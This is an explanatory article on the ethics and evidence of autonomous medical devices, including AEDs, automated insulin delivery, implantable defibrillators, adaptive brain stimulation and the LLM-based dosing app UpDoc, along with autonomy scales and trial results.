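# Connected health devices that act without clinician review: the ethics of delegating medical decisions

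## What does it mean for a health device to act without clinician review?

Some medical devices choose a treatment and give it before any clinician reviews the case. Insulin pumps adjust their dosing every few minutes, implanted defibrillators shock a dangerous heart rhythm, brain stimulators change their output, and some software now tells patients how much of a drug to take. The automated external defibrillators on the walls of airports, schools and government buildings are an older example.

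An automated external defibrillator (AED) is a portable device for treating sudden cardiac arrest, in which the heart abruptly stops beating. A bystander sticks electrode pads to the patient's chest. The device reads the heart's electrical activity, and its software decides whether a shock may correct the rhythm, which is chiefly the case for ventricular fibrillation (a disorganised quivering that pumps no blood). *Automated External Defibrillators (AEDs)*, from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes two designs. A semi-automated model prompts the user to press a button to deliver the shock, while a fully automated model delivers it with no user intervention. If a shock would not help, the AED advises against one and guides the user through cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). Typical users have some CPR or basic life support training but no certification to analyse a heart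 rhythm, according to *Evaluation Background*, a guide from the medical equipment evaluator ECRI, so usually nobody on the scene can check the device's reading.

Devices have acted without clinician review for more than forty years. Atkins, in a history of the automated external defibrillator (AED), traces the first report of an "automatic cardiac resuscitator" to Diack and colleagues in 1979. According to the trade publisher HMP Global Learning Network, their device, the Heart-Aid, grew out of the idea of something that could hang on a wall like a fire extinguisher. *Use of an automated external defibrillator-pacemaker by ambulance staff* (Jaggarao, Heber and colleagues, 1982) reported on 27 patients whom ambulance crews had treated with a device that detected the rhythm and delivered the shock by itself. *Public use of automated external defibrillators* (Caffrey, Willoughby and colleagues,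 2002) studied AEDs placed a brisk 60-to-90-second walk apart in three Chicago airports for passers-by to use. Ten of the 18 patients with ventricular fibrillation were alive and neurologically intact a year later. The rescuers of 6 of the 11 patients whom bystanders successfully resuscitated had never trained on or used an AED, though 3 of those rescuers had medical degrees.

### Withholding treatment is also a decision

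Most of an AED's decisions are decisions not to shock. *Automated external defibrillator and operator performance in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Zijlstra, Bekkers and colleagues, 2017) examined 1,114 recordings containing 3,310 rhythm analyses. The devices advised against a shock in 2,219 analyses, about two thirds of the total, and 26 of those were wrong. They advised a shock in the other 1,091, and 44 of those were wrong.

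By those numbers, needless shocks look more common than missed ones. An older study of 3,448 rhythms, *Performance and error analysis of automated external defibrillator use* (2001), found nearly the reverse, with 2 inappropriate shocks and 130 shockable rhythms that went unshocked. (The device accounted for 55 of the 130 and its operator for 70.) The two mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. Only 2 of the shocks that followed wrong advice in the study by Zijlstra and colleagues changed the patient's rhythm, whereas the FDA estimates that the chance of survival falls by 7% to 10% for every minute a patient stays in a life-threatening rhythm. A bystander also sees no sign that a shock was wrongly withheld, because the device advises against shocking and the death looks like the result of the original illness.

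The same is true of an insulin pump that suspends delivery or software that leaves a blood-pressure dose unchanged. Anyone who audits only what such a device did will miss some of its decisions, possibly including the worst ones.

### Connected devices and closed loops

A connected health device senses a patient's condition and exchanges data with other devices, an app or a remote server. Early AEDs sensed a patient's condition but did not exchange data. Modern ones often have wireless connectivity, according to *Racial and Geographic Disparities in Automated External Defibrillator Use During EMS Encounters* (2026).

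In a connected device, the part that decides can be separate from the part that touches the patient. For *Implantable Smart Technologies (IST)*, Haddow, Harmon and Gilman (2015) interviewed eleven experts about implants, including an engineer who described a glaucoma sensor that had been in development. A chip in the eye would measure pressure and send it to a computer, which would work out whether the value was abnormal for that person and, if so, signal back to release a drug. A lawyer in the same study thought it made no difference whether the computer was across the room or on another continent, but it did matter whether the system itself responded, since one that only passes a reading to a clinician, who then fetches a syringe, is a monitor.

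The engineer's sensor is part of a closed loop, a system that measures a bodily variable, computes a response, delivers it and measures again. Official definitions differ on how many of these steps they require. Johner Institute, a consultancy on medical device regulation, quotes Canada's definition, under which a closed-loop system lets a device "sense, interpret, and treat" a condition without human intervention. It objects that this would include a device that treats once and never measures again. It prefers the FDA's definition, which requires the device to adjust or maintain a physiological variable using feedback from a sensor. Automated insulin delivery meets that requirement because when glucose falls, the algorithm cuts the insulin, and a few minutes later the sensor shows whether that was enough. An anaesthesia machine that adjusts the dose of anaesthetic based on the gas the patient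 breathes out also meets it.

The AED is a borderline case. European device law mentions it alongside closed loops, but Johner Institute argues that it has no real feedback unless the rhythm it is reading results from its own earlier, failed shock. This matters in practice because a closed loop with an accurate sensor can detect the effect of a slightly wrong dose in the next measurement and correct it, while an AED has few chances to correct an error this way.

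### Informing, directing and acting

Devices also differ in whether they inform, direct or act. Devices that only inform produce a reading, a warning or a diagnosis, and leave someone to decide what to do about it. Even this can happen without a clinician. *Finding a Safe, Efficacious, and Ethical Path Through the Development Process*, by Abramoff, Tobey and Char, describes a system that diagnoses diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, with no physician interpreting the result. Devices that direct tell a patient or bystander what to do, and that person does it, as with a semi-automated AED or an app that instructs its user to take a larger dose. Devices that act carry out the treatment themselves.

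For ethical purposes, a health device acts alone when it carries out a decision, or directs the patient to carry it out, without a clinician reviewing that decision first. One could object to grouping these two cases, since a person who has to press a button can refuse. In *Use of automated external defibrillators by a U.S. airline*, the device advised a shock for all 14 patients with documented ventricular fibrillation, and in one case the family asked for it to be withheld. A fully automated model would have given the family less opportunity to refuse.

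But being able to refuse a device's instruction is different from reviewing it, because the person following the instruction usually can't judge whether it is right. Relying on that person also adds a way for the treatment to fail. Zijlstra and colleagues counted 59 shocks that an automated external defibrillator (AED) advised but the patient never received. In 33 cases the operator failed to deliver the shock, in 17 somebody had removed the AED, and in 8 the operator pressed the "off" button. They concluded that fully automatic models might prevent most AED errors. It seems right to treat the bystander's button press as part of carrying out the device's decision, even though the bystander occasionally vetoes it.

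### When a clinician can be involved

Clinician review means that a qualified professional examines a particular decision, before or after it takes effect. Clinicians also influence these devices in other ways, and can do so at four points.

Clinicians can be involved in choosing the standing settings, which are the targets, limits and rules within which the device later makes individual decisions. A doctor who prescribes an automated insulin system, for example, agrees a glucose target with the patient and checks the dosing parameters. The extent of this involvement varies a lot. According to *Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Tachycardia Therapies*, the first defibrillator implanted in a patient, in February 1980, was not programmable and could only recognise and stop ventricular fibrillation. The patient's doctors therefore had no settings to choose after deciding to implant it.

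Clinicians can approve or reject each decision before the device acts, which engineers call having a human in the loop. They can also watch while the device works and step in if something looks wrong, which is called having a human on the loop. Watching only helps if there is time to step in. A clinician has time when a change of blood-pressure drug plays out over weeks, but not when a defibrillator delivers a shock.

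Clinicians can also review what a device did afterwards. For the 2001 AED study, a paramedic and a physician independently read every recording downloaded from the devices, and a medical director settled their disagreements. This kind of review comes too late to help the patient on the recording, but it can show whether the algorithm or the training needs changing before the next patient.

| Device | When settings are fixed | Before each decision | During | Afterwards |
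| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public AED | Maker's experts, for all patients alike | Nobody | Bystander, until a crew arrives | Clinician, if someone downloads the recording |
| Implantable defibrillator (current) | Cardiologist, for this patient | Nobody | Usually nobody | Clinic, from stored episodes |
| Automated insulin delivery | Clinician and patient | Nobody | Patient or carer | Clinic, from downloaded data |
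| Software that recommends a drug dose to a doctor | Maker and clinic | Doctor | Not applicable | Doctor, at follow-up |

"Without clinician review" usually means that no clinician reviews each decision before the device acts. It rarely means that no clinician was ever involved, but defenders of these devices sometimes give that earlier involvement too much weight. A doctor who approves a glucose target has examined a rule, but not the dose it produces at three in the morning after an unusual dinner, and she may never have pictured that case. The value of her earlier involvement depends on how well the settings account for the situations the device will encounter.

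### Levels of autonomy

"Autonomous" and "not autonomous" are too coarse as categories, so people have proposed graded scales. The usual starting point for medical AI is Bitterman, Aerts and Mak (2020), who adapted the car industry's levels for self-driving vehicles. *When Doctors and AI Interact* lists their five levels as data presentation, clinical decision support, conditional automation, high automation and full automation. According to *Defining autonomy in medical AI*, the scale was meant to provide a risk-based model that could inform regulation and clinical evaluation. Medical engineering already had a similar scale. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* describes a 2017 international technical report that grades equipment by its part in generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result.

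The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI) published a more concrete scale in February 2026, in the results of a workshop with health systems, insurers, developers and federal agencies. The scale describes the prescribing of blood-pressure drugs.

| Level | What the technology does | What the clinician does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, assistive | Displays blood-pressure trends | Reviews the data and decides |
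| 2, semi-autonomous | Recommends a change of medication, or escalates an out-of-range value | Must approve |
| 3, supervised autonomy | Instructs the patient to change the dose, using an approved algorithm | Intervenes only if a reading crosses a safety threshold |
| 4, full autonomy | Starts and adjusts prescriptions independently | No oversight |

A device starts to act without clinician review when it moves from the semi-autonomous level to the supervised level, where the clinician no longer approves each change. At the time of its assessment, PHTI placed most commercial products at the first two levels, found supervised autonomy "limited in practice", and called full autonomy hypothetical because no FDA-cleared product operated without oversight.

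That last statement can be true only if standing settings and later check-ups count as oversight, because automated insulin systems with FDA clearance were already changing doses all day without anyone approving the changes. The same document describes a pilot in Utah in which an AI system renews routine prescriptions "without any human involvement". The pilot, which the state approved, covers 190 common medications and excludes painkillers, drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and injectables. Renewing an existing prescription is a smaller step than starting or adjusting a treatment. Still, the pilot is close enough to full autonomy that "hypothetical" should be read as describing only blood-pressure prescribing in early 2026.

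The same level number also means different things on different scales. In *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* (2026), level 3 means that a robot carries out a predefined task after the dentist starts it, while the dentist supervises and can interrupt. On the blood-pressure scale, level 3 means that the clinician may not look at all unless an alarm goes off. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* (2026) argues for replacing the single label with separate reports of what the robot can do, what the AI can recommend, how far the work can proceed without input, and who sets goals, approves high-risk actions, overrides the system and answers for it. Separate reports are clumsier but probably better. Even then, a scale of involvement doesn't measure how much harm a wrong decision would do. A public AED, for example, makes life-and-death decisions with almost no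 clinician involvement on the day.

*When Doctors and AI Interact* argues more fundamentally that it is hard to speak of a medical system's autonomy at all, because its algorithms depend on the many people who helped define their instructions. This is a fair warning against treating the device as a free agent. But the levels of autonomy are still useful, because there is a real difference between a dose that a clinician reviews before the patient receives it and one that no clinician reviews, regardless of who wrote the code.

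### The device's autonomy and the patient's

Long before any of these scales existed, medical ethics used "autonomy" to mean the extent to which a patient governs her own life, including what happens to her body. A device's autonomy is the extent to which it operates unaided. Much of the debate mixes the two meanings, but a device can become more autonomous without making the patient less so.

Haddow and colleagues conclude that smart technology "can give autonomy whilst simultaneously taking it away", and their comparison of two implants shows how. A cochlear implant, which replaces hearing by stimulating the auditory nerve, has an external part that the user can take off whenever she likes. An implantable defibrillator sits inside the chest and delivers painful shocks at unpredictable times. It operates more independently than the cochlear implant and leaves the patient with less control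 from moment to moment, but a shock may also have saved her life and, with it, her ability to make any decisions.

A less autonomous device does not necessarily give the patient more say. If software has to wait for a doctor to approve each change of dose, the doctor gains control. One participant in the PHTI workshop observed that some patients will want to talk to their clinician before any change of medication, while others trust the traditional health system less and may prefer to deal with the AI directly.

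The conflict hardly arises with an AED, because a patient in cardiac arrest is unconscious and can neither agree nor refuse. Haddow and colleagues point out that the 1960s proposals for self-regulating implants also assumed an unconscious user, a hypothetical space traveller, so nobody had to ask how it would feel to lose control. People with insulin pumps, however, are awake for most of the day, and many have their own views about what their dose should be.

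## How do these devices reach and carry out a decision?

Insulin pumps, defibrillators, brain stimulators and dosing apps all compare a measurement with limits that somebody chose beforehand. They differ in who chose the limits, how fast they act on the comparison, and how much the patient can intervene.

### Automated insulin delivery

An automated insulin delivery system links a glucose sensor under the skin to an insulin pump through a dosing algorithm. The pump delivers insulin as a slow background flow (basal insulin) and as larger single doses (boluses), which are usually given to cover a meal or bring down a high reading. ADCES (2026), the American association of diabetes educators, compared five current systems, all of which adjust the basal flow every five minutes, or 288 decisions a day.

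Control-IQ+, the algorithm on Tandem Diabetes Care's pumps, is a convenient example because the company publishes its thresholds. The algorithm uses sensor readings to predict glucose 30 minutes ahead, and the prediction determines what the pump does (*Control-IQ+ Technology*, 2025).

| Predicted glucose (mg/dL) | What the pump does |
| --- | --- |
| Below 70 | Stops basal insulin |
| 70 to 112.5 | Reduces basal insulin |
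| 112.5 to 160 | Keeps to the programmed basal rate |
| 160 to 180 | Increases basal insulin |
| Above 180 | Can also give an automatic correction bolus |

According to Tandem Diabetes Care, the algorithm sets a correction bolus by calculating the dose that would bring glucose down to 110 mg/dL and delivering 60% of it. It gives no automatic bolus within 60 minutes of another bolus being delivered or cancelled. Cambridge University Hospitals tells its patients that the calculation also allows for "insulin on board", which is insulin from earlier doses that is still working.

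A simplified teaching model shows how these pieces fit together. (The real algorithm also changes the basal flow at the same time, which the model ignores.)

- Full correction = (predicted glucose − target) ÷ correction factor − active insulin
- Dose delivered = 60% of the full correction

The correction factor is how much one unit of insulin lowers a person's glucose. Suppose glucose is steady at 200 mg/dL, so the forecast is also 200. The target is 110, one unit lowers glucose by 50, and no earlier insulin is active. The full correction is (200 − 110) ÷ 50 = 1.8 units. The device gives 60% of that, or 1.08 units, which should lower glucose by 54 mg/dL to about 146, still above the target but out of the high range.

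Capping the dose limits the harm if one of the numbers in the calculation is wrong. Suppose one unit lowers this person's glucose by 80 mg/dL today, perhaps because she went for a long walk. The full 1.8 units would lower it by 144, to 56 mg/dL, which is dangerously low. The capped dose would lower it by about 86, to 114. If the cap leaves her glucose too high, the sensor will show it and the device can give more later, but insulin can't be removed once it has been given.

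The allowance for active insulin also keeps the device from giving too much insulin while an earlier dose is still working. If glucose has fallen only to 190 an hour later, and 0.8 units of the first dose are still active, reaching the target would take 1.6 units. The device subtracts the active 0.8 units and gives 60% of the remaining 0.8, or 0.48 units. A device that ignored the earlier dose would give 0.96 units, twice as much, and would repeat the error at every later correction.

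Tandem fixed the thresholds, the 60% figure and the target in advance. The FDA's decision summary, which the consultancy Innolitics reprints in *Control-IQ+ technology* (2026), describes the glucose targets as "not individually customizable", though they change with the mode. The target is 112.5 to 120 mg/dL in Sleep mode and 140 to 160 in Exercise mode. The user enters her weight and her total daily insulin, which she should establish with a clinician. She and the clinician also choose the basal rates, the correction factor and the ratio that converts carbohydrates into insulin.

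The correction factor matters most of these. It affects the basal flow, the automatic boluses and those that users give themselves, according to Tandem Diabetes Care's *Correction Factor* (2026). *How to Make Control IQ Adjustments* (2026), a guide hosted by NHS Forth Valley, suggests a factor below 1,580 divided by the pump's total daily insulin. For someone who uses 32 units a day, that is below about 49, close to the 50 in the example. A smaller factor gives larger doses. A clinician who changes it from 50 to 40 raises the device's dose at 200 mg/dL from 1.08 to 1.35 units, and also increases every later correction without seeing any of them.

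People also find ways around the settings they can't change. Control-IQ was not designed specifically for pregnancy, when doctors want glucose lower than usual. In the trial that supported its clearance for pregnant women with type 1 diabetes, participants ran the device in Sleep mode most of the time to get a lower target, but this mode also turns off automatic boluses.

Other makers divide the choices differently. Omnipod 5 offers targets from 100 to 150 mg/dL in steps of ten and forecasts 60 minutes ahead, while twiist lets the user choose any correction range between 87 and 180 and forecasts six hours ahead, ADCES reports. Nearly all of these systems still need the user to enter the carbohydrates in a meal, because the algorithm cannot see lunch coming. (The iLet pump asks only whether the meal is usual, larger or smaller.)

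The patient can stop much of what the pump does. A Control-IQ+ user can switch off the automation from her phone, start Exercise mode or give herself a bolus. If she cancels a bolus, the 60-minute rule also delays the next automatic one. The MiniMed 780G lets its user turn off automatic corrections, but it is stricter about meal boluses, because she can't change the amount the system suggests. These controls don't help much while she is asleep, which is when many people most want the automation. By three in the morning, the pump has made about forty decisions since midnight.

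### Implantable defibrillators

An implantable defibrillator has seconds to decide. It measures the time between heartbeats through an electrode in the heart and treats "by preset rules" (AbuBaha, Barqawi and colleagues, 2026, *Closed‐Loop AI Systems for Arrhythmia Management*).

The cardiologist first divides heart rates into zones. The device starts counting beats when the heart rate reaches the slowest treatment zone, and does not treat a fast rhythm below that zone. AbuBaha and colleagues describe a trial on fast ventricular tachycardia, a rapid rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers, at rates of 188 to 250 beats a minute, or one beat every 240 to 319 milliseconds.

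The device starts treatment only after it counts enough fast beats. The ADVANCE III trial compared two settings for this count. The standard setting required 18 of the last 24 intervals between beats to be fast, and the longer one required 30 of the last 40. Requiring a proportion lets the device tolerate an occasional beat that it misses or misreads. At a steady 200 beats a minute, 18 intervals take 5.4 seconds and 30 take 9. Many fast rhythms stop by themselves, and the longer setting gives them 3.6 more seconds to do so. It led to fewer inappropriate shocks without more fainting.

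A rhythm can also be fast, sustained and harmless. Somebody running upstairs may reach the same rate as somebody with a mild ventricular tachycardia, so defibrillators apply further tests:

- *Onset.* Exercise raises the heart rate gradually, while a dangerous rhythm usually starts with a jump.
- *Regularity.* Ventricular tachycardia tends to be regular. Atrial fibrillation, a common disorder of the upper chambers that is rarely an immediate danger, produces uneven intervals.
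- *Shape.* The device compares the electrical signal of each beat with a stored template of the patient's normal beat.
- *Upper and lower chambers.* If the device also has an electrode in an upper chamber, it can check which chambers are beating faster.

Each test is a rule of thumb with known exceptions. For instance, a dangerous rhythm that begins while the patient is running may show no clear jump in heart rate. Cardiologists usually apply the tests only in the slower zones, because wrongly withholding treatment at the highest rates could kill the patient within minutes.

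If these checks all indicate that the rhythm is dangerous, the device selects a treatment from the programmed sequence. In many zones it tries antitachycardia pacing first, a short burst of small pulses slightly faster than the rhythm, which can break the electrical circuit sustaining it. Pacing usually causes no pain, and in the PainFREE Rx II trial it ended roughly 70% of fast ventricular tachycardia episodes without a shock. The defibrillator is a closed loop because it reads the rhythm again after pacing and moves on to more pacing or a shock if the dangerous rhythm persists.

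The cardiologist sets the zones, the counts, the tests and the order of treatments. The device checks whether the current rhythm meets those criteria. Choosing 30 intervals over 18 is a moral choice as well as a technical one, since it accepts a higher risk of delayed treatment to lower the risk of a painful and needless shock. The cardiologist makes that choice in a clinic, perhaps years before the device applies it.

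The patient can do almost nothing to stop the device. A clinician can suspend shock treatment on most models by holding a magnet over the chest, and can reprogram the device at a visit. But a patient who feels her heart racing has perhaps ten seconds to act, and she cannot tell whether a shock would save her or be a mistake. The user of a Control-IQ+ insulin pump has far more chance to intervene because insulin takes hours to work. The sophistication of the algorithms has little to do with this difference, since Control-IQ+ runs the more elaborate forecast.

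### Responsive and adaptive brain stimulation

Conventional brain stimulators deliver constant pulses at a strength that a clinician sets. Closed-loop versions measure brain activity and change the stimulation in response.

Responsive neurostimulation treats epilepsy that starts in an identifiable part of the brain. Electrodes near that place record continuously, and the device looks for electrical patterns that tend to appear before or at the start of a seizure. When a pattern crosses the threshold, the device, like a defibrillator, responds with brief pulses to disrupt it. In *Closed-loop neuromodulation*, Lu and Miao (2026) report a delay of roughly 100 to 500 milliseconds between signal and stimulation.

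Adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease adjusts a treatment that is already running. Haag, Starke and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical gaps in closed-loop neurotechnology*, describe how it tracks "beta" activity, a rhythm that the electrodes pick up from a small structure deep in the brain. Beta activity cycles 13 to 30 times a second, and strong beta tends to accompany stiffness and slow movement. Lu and Miao classify the controller as "dual-threshold". Typically, the device raises the current when beta power goes above an upper threshold, lowers it when beta power drops below a lower one, and holds it steady in between. The gap between the thresholds keeps the current from repeatedly rising and falling when beta power hovers near one of them.

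Some stimulators adjust continuously, without a trigger. Lu and Miao describe spinal cord stimulators for chronic pain that measure how strongly the nerves responded to a pulse and adjust the next ones within about 50 to 100 milliseconds. This keeps pain relief steadier when the patient bends or lies down, movements that shift the spinal cord relative to the electrode. The controller can account for how far the response is from its target, how long the error has lasted and how fast it is changing. Engineers call this proportional-integral-derivative control, and cruise control in cars commonly uses a version of it.

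For all these devices, clinicians choose the signal, the thresholds and the range within which the current may vary. These settings can be hard to get right. Haag and colleagues cite research on deep brain stimulation in which trained specialists took a long time to program the devices and, for some patients, never found the best settings.

A further difficulty is that beta power is only a proxy for what the patient wants, which is to walk, speak and hold a cup. The insulin pump mostly avoids this difficulty because glucose is itself what doctors want to control. A stimulator could keep beta power between its thresholds while the current slurred the patient's speech, a side effect that Lu and Miao list for implanted stimulators. By the algorithm's measure, the treatment would be working, and only the patient or someone near her could report the problem.

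Patients with deep brain stimulators generally carry a controller that can switch the stimulation off or select another program that the clinician has approved. But they can't review the device's individual adjustments, because these happen too fast and the patient may not feel them.

### UpDoc

UpDoc is an app that works over days, telling adults with type 2 diabetes who use insulin how much to take. The FDA (2025) cleared it on 23 December 2025 under the number K253281, as a prescription-only drug dose calculator. The patient reports her glucose readings, meals, symptoms and insulin use by typing, talking to an "UpDoc Agent" or using a connected glucose meter. The software then gives her an instruction, which she carries out herself with an ordinary injection.

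The clinician sets the treatment plan in a web portal. The plan specifies the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets and the rule for adjusting the dose. It also covers what should happen if the patient reports low glucose, high glucose or particular symptoms. The cloud software applies the adjustment rule to the patient's data to compute the new dose.

If the plan starts a patient on 20 units a day and her readings stay above the target, the rule calls for an increase. By default, no single change may exceed 20% (4 units here), though the clinician can set another limit. Depending on the insulin, the clinician may allow an increase every 3 to 10 days. Decreases can happen daily because the immediate danger of insulin is low glucose. Repeated decreases trigger a clinician review.

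The 20% limit applies to each step, so it restricts the total increase less than it seems to. If the plan allowed full 20% increases every three days and the readings stayed high, the dose would go from 20 units to almost 50 in fifteen days. d-Nav, UpDoc's predecessor for regulatory purposes, allows increases no more than weekly, so the same 20% steps would raise the dose to about 29 units over that period. A careful clinician would rarely write such an aggressive plan, but the example shows that the patient's safety depends heavily on the maximum dose, which the clinician may enter once and forget.

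The software handles symptoms more strictly. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan covers, the software follows the plan, which may call for a different dose or a lock. If she reports one that the plan doesn't cover, the system locks and tells her to seek medical attention. This counts as escalation because the software hands over a case it isn't allowed to decide, although the patient has to reach a person herself.

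The patient can refuse any instruction by not injecting the dose. UpDoc prompts her to record what she took, so a refusal becomes part of the data for the next decision. She has more control over each dose than an insulin pump user does, but she is probably less able to tell when she should refuse one, because a dose that changes every few days gives her little immediate feedback.

**What the language model may decide.** UpDoc's maker describes it as the first FDA-cleared medical software to use "patient-facing large language models", which produce text by predicting likely continuations. The FDA's two public documents on the clearance never mention a language model, but they leave very little room for one to choose a dose. The FDA's summary describes instructions based "solely on a treatment protocol defined by the prescribing healthcare provider" and adds that UpDoc does not interpret or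 diagnose symptoms. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* separates a "Conversation Service" from a "Clinical Service". It also requires later changes to keep "deterministic insulin dosing logic", so the same inputs and settings must always produce the same dose.

On that basis, a language model may ask the questions, record the answers and pass on the instruction, but it may not set the dose, change the adjustment rule or judge that an unlisted symptom is nothing to worry about. *The Weekly Inference*, from the American law firm Steptoe, also interprets the design as using a locked algorithm for the dose and a language model for the conversation.

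In its June 2026 announcement, UpDoc (2026) describes the product in much grander terms, as "physician-grade agentic AI". "Agentic" usually describes software that chooses its own steps towards a goal. Sharif Vakili, the chief executive, says that clinicians will deploy agents to "complete tasks autonomously on their behalf", much as engineers deploy coding agents. In the announcement's example, the platform detects that a patient's glucose is drifting, starts to adjust her insulin "within physician-approved parameters", triggers a follow-up test and records everything in her medical file, without an appointment.

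The insulin adjustment in that story fits the clearance. It is less clear that the follow-up test does, because the outputs that the FDA lists for patients do not include ordering a laboratory test. They are a new dose and instructions to check blood sugar, eat something sweet, contact the clinician or seek medical attention. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) raised the possibility that the announcement referred to a newer clearance that was not yet public, while Steptoe tied it to the December clearance. Vakili has rejected the label "AI doctor", as Digital Health Insights reported in *With UpDoc clearance, FDA sets path for care augmented by AI* (2026).

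UpDoc can fairly be called "autonomous" in one sense, because no clinician approves each dose change before the patient hears it. On the scale PHTI proposed for blood-pressure drugs, this would be supervised autonomy. "Agentic" is misleading if it suggests that a language model works out the treatment. A coding agent can try one approach, drop it and invent another, but the dosing part of UpDoc must not do this.

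The language model can still affect the dose even when it doesn't do the arithmetic. Innolitics argues that the greatest risk in such a design is that the model extracts the wrong facts (recording a spoken "115" as "150", for example), so the calculator works correctly from wrong inputs. The conversation also matters after the calculation, because patients can receive their instructions by voice or chat. The FDA cleared UpDoc based on software, cybersecurity and usability testing, without clinical testing of the product, though its founders had earlier run a trial of a voice-based system at Stanford.

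UpDoc's clearance also lets its maker change some parts of the software that a clinician's plan depends on without a new application, as long as the changes are on an agreed list and pass specified tests. The list includes changes to the number of readings that the software averages, the highest dose a clinician can configure and the definition of "hypoglycemia symptoms". The maker has to notify users, but a clinician who approved a plan in January could be relying on slightly different defaults by June.

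### Fixed, adaptive and generative rules

These devices use three kinds of decision rule, and the kind of rule affects what a clinician can know in advance.

With a fixed rule, the same measurements and settings always lead to the same action. The defibrillator is the clearest case. A cardiologist who knows its zones and counts can work out from a heart rhythm recording what the device would do. Testers can also run thousands of old recordings through the rule before any patient relies on it. The weakness is that when the patient changes, the rule stays the same until somebody reprograms it.

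Adaptive rules use the patient's history to change how the device responds. Among insulin pumps, Control-IQ+ and twiist start from basal rates that a person programmed. According to ADCES, the MiniMed 780G instead calculates its own baseline from the patient's total daily insulin and updates it every midnight, and Omnipod 5 does so whenever the user changes the pod. Two people with identical settings and readings can therefore get different doses because they needed different amounts of insulin the week before.

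Adaptation saves work and catches gradual changes that a clinic visit every few months would miss, but the clinician can no longer tell what the device will do by reading its settings. Someone who needed extra insulin during a week of flu may start her recovery with a baseline that still reflects the illness, and the device's adjustments every five minutes then have to bring it down. The rule is still deterministic, since an engineer with the full history could reproduce each dose afterwards, but a doctor could not do that in ten minutes from the settings page.

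More ambitious systems would learn the rule itself. In reinforcement learning, software tries actions and learns to favour those that score higher. AbuBaha and colleagues discuss its use for heart rhythms, where the evidence so far comes from computer simulations. They warn that such software can try harmful actions as it learns and behave unpredictably in conditions it did not meet in training. They propose a fixed-rule supervisor that checks every action the system suggests and vetoes any outside approved limits. This would contain the worst errors, but a treatment within the limits could still be wrong for the patient.

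Most systems that use language models choose each word partly at random, so a patient who says the same thing on Monday and Tuesday may get different replies. Developers can reduce the randomness, but a small change in the patient's wording or an update to the model may still change the reply. Innolitics points out that the FDA's public record on UpDoc doesn't identify the model, its version or its settings.

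This variety is often useful in conversation, since people describe their symptoms in many ways and a rigid menu would miss some of them. It would be very hard to defend in a dose calculation, because testers can check a fixed calculation against its specification but can only sample a language model's replies and estimate how often it goes wrong. A design like UpDoc's confines that uncertainty to the conversation, so the most important tests are whether the software records what patients said and whether patients hear the dose it calculated.

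## Do patients do better when the device acts alone?

In randomised trials, patients mostly did better with insulin pumps and defibrillators that act alone than with the usual alternative. The evidence is weaker for adaptive brain stimulation, and for dosing software it is promising but comes from very few patients. The usual alternative is rarely a clinician who checks each decision, so these trials support the claim that the devices work more strongly than the claim that clinician review adds nothing.

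### Insulin pumps in type 1 diabetes

Trials of automated insulin delivery usually use a continuous sensor to measure time in range, the percentage of time that a patient's glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. One percentage point is about 14 minutes a day. Time in range is a stand-in for patients' goals of avoiding dangerous lows now and damage to the eyes, kidneys and nerves over decades. It counts readings of 190 and 45 as equally out of range, although the second is an emergency, so researchers report time below 70 separately. Most trials also report glycated haemoglobin (HbA1c), a blood test that reflects average glucose over the previous two or three months.

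Brown, Kovatchev and Beck (2019), in *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, randomly assigned 168 patients aged 14 to 71 at seven American university centres. For 26 weeks, 112 of them used Control-IQ, the predecessor of Control-IQ+, and 56 used a pump and a glucose sensor without the automation. Time in range rose from 61% to 71% with Control-IQ and stayed at 59% without it. The adjusted difference was 11 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9 to 14), or 2.6 hours a day. Compared with the control group, the Control-IQ group finished with HbA1c 0.33 percentage points lower and spent 13 fewer minutes a day with glucose below 70 mg/dL.

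The advantage was larger at night (17 points) than during the day (11 points). At five in the morning, the median time in range was 89% with the closed loop and 62% without it. The algorithm targets a lower glucose level in the second half of the night, but patients in the control group were also at a disadvantage because they were usually asleep and couldn't adjust anything.

No patient in either group had severe hypoglycaemia, meaning low glucose that alters consciousness so much that the person needs help. One closed-loop patient developed diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids caused by a lack of insulin, after the tubing that delivers insulin failed. The closed-loop group reported 17 adverse events and the control group 2, although the closed-loop group was only twice as large. Brown and colleagues suspect that stricter reporting rules for an experimental pump explain the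 gap. Their ketone measurements give this some support, since high levels occurred on 14 of 20,571 patient-days with the closed loop and on 15 of 10,285 without.

The trial also had a software error that sometimes stopped insulin for up to several hours or gave a wrong bolus when delivery restarted. The error caused no serious adverse events, but the researchers suspended automation for 33 patients, for a median of 14 days, until an update was ready. They kept this period in the analysis, so the 11-point benefit includes time when automation was off for some patients in the closed-loop group.

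Later trials of the same technology had similar results. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* pooled seven randomised trials and found a gain of 11.75 points in time in range, but no clear reduction in daytime lows.

These results don't necessarily carry over to other systems. In an earlier three-month trial, the same algorithm produced a gain of only 4.8 points when it ran on a mobile phone. Brown and colleagues also cite a 12-week trial in which a different algorithm produced a gain of 9.2 points, but the closed-loop group had five episodes of severe hypoglycaemia.

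### Insulin pumps in type 2 diabetes

SmartAdjust, the algorithm in the Omnipod 5 pump, was the first automated system cleared for type 2 diabetes, but the evidence for it was weaker. According to the FDA, 289 adults used it for 13 weeks. Their glucose control was better than before the study in every demographic group, and none had a serious adverse event related to the technology.

This study had no control group. *The Artificial Pancreas and Type 1 Diabetes*, a review, notes that without one "efficacy cannot be assessed". People often join a study when their glucose is unusually high, and some of them would have improved anyway. They also receive training and attention, and many of the 289 were taking other diabetes drugs. A before-and-after comparison can't separate these effects from the effect of the device.

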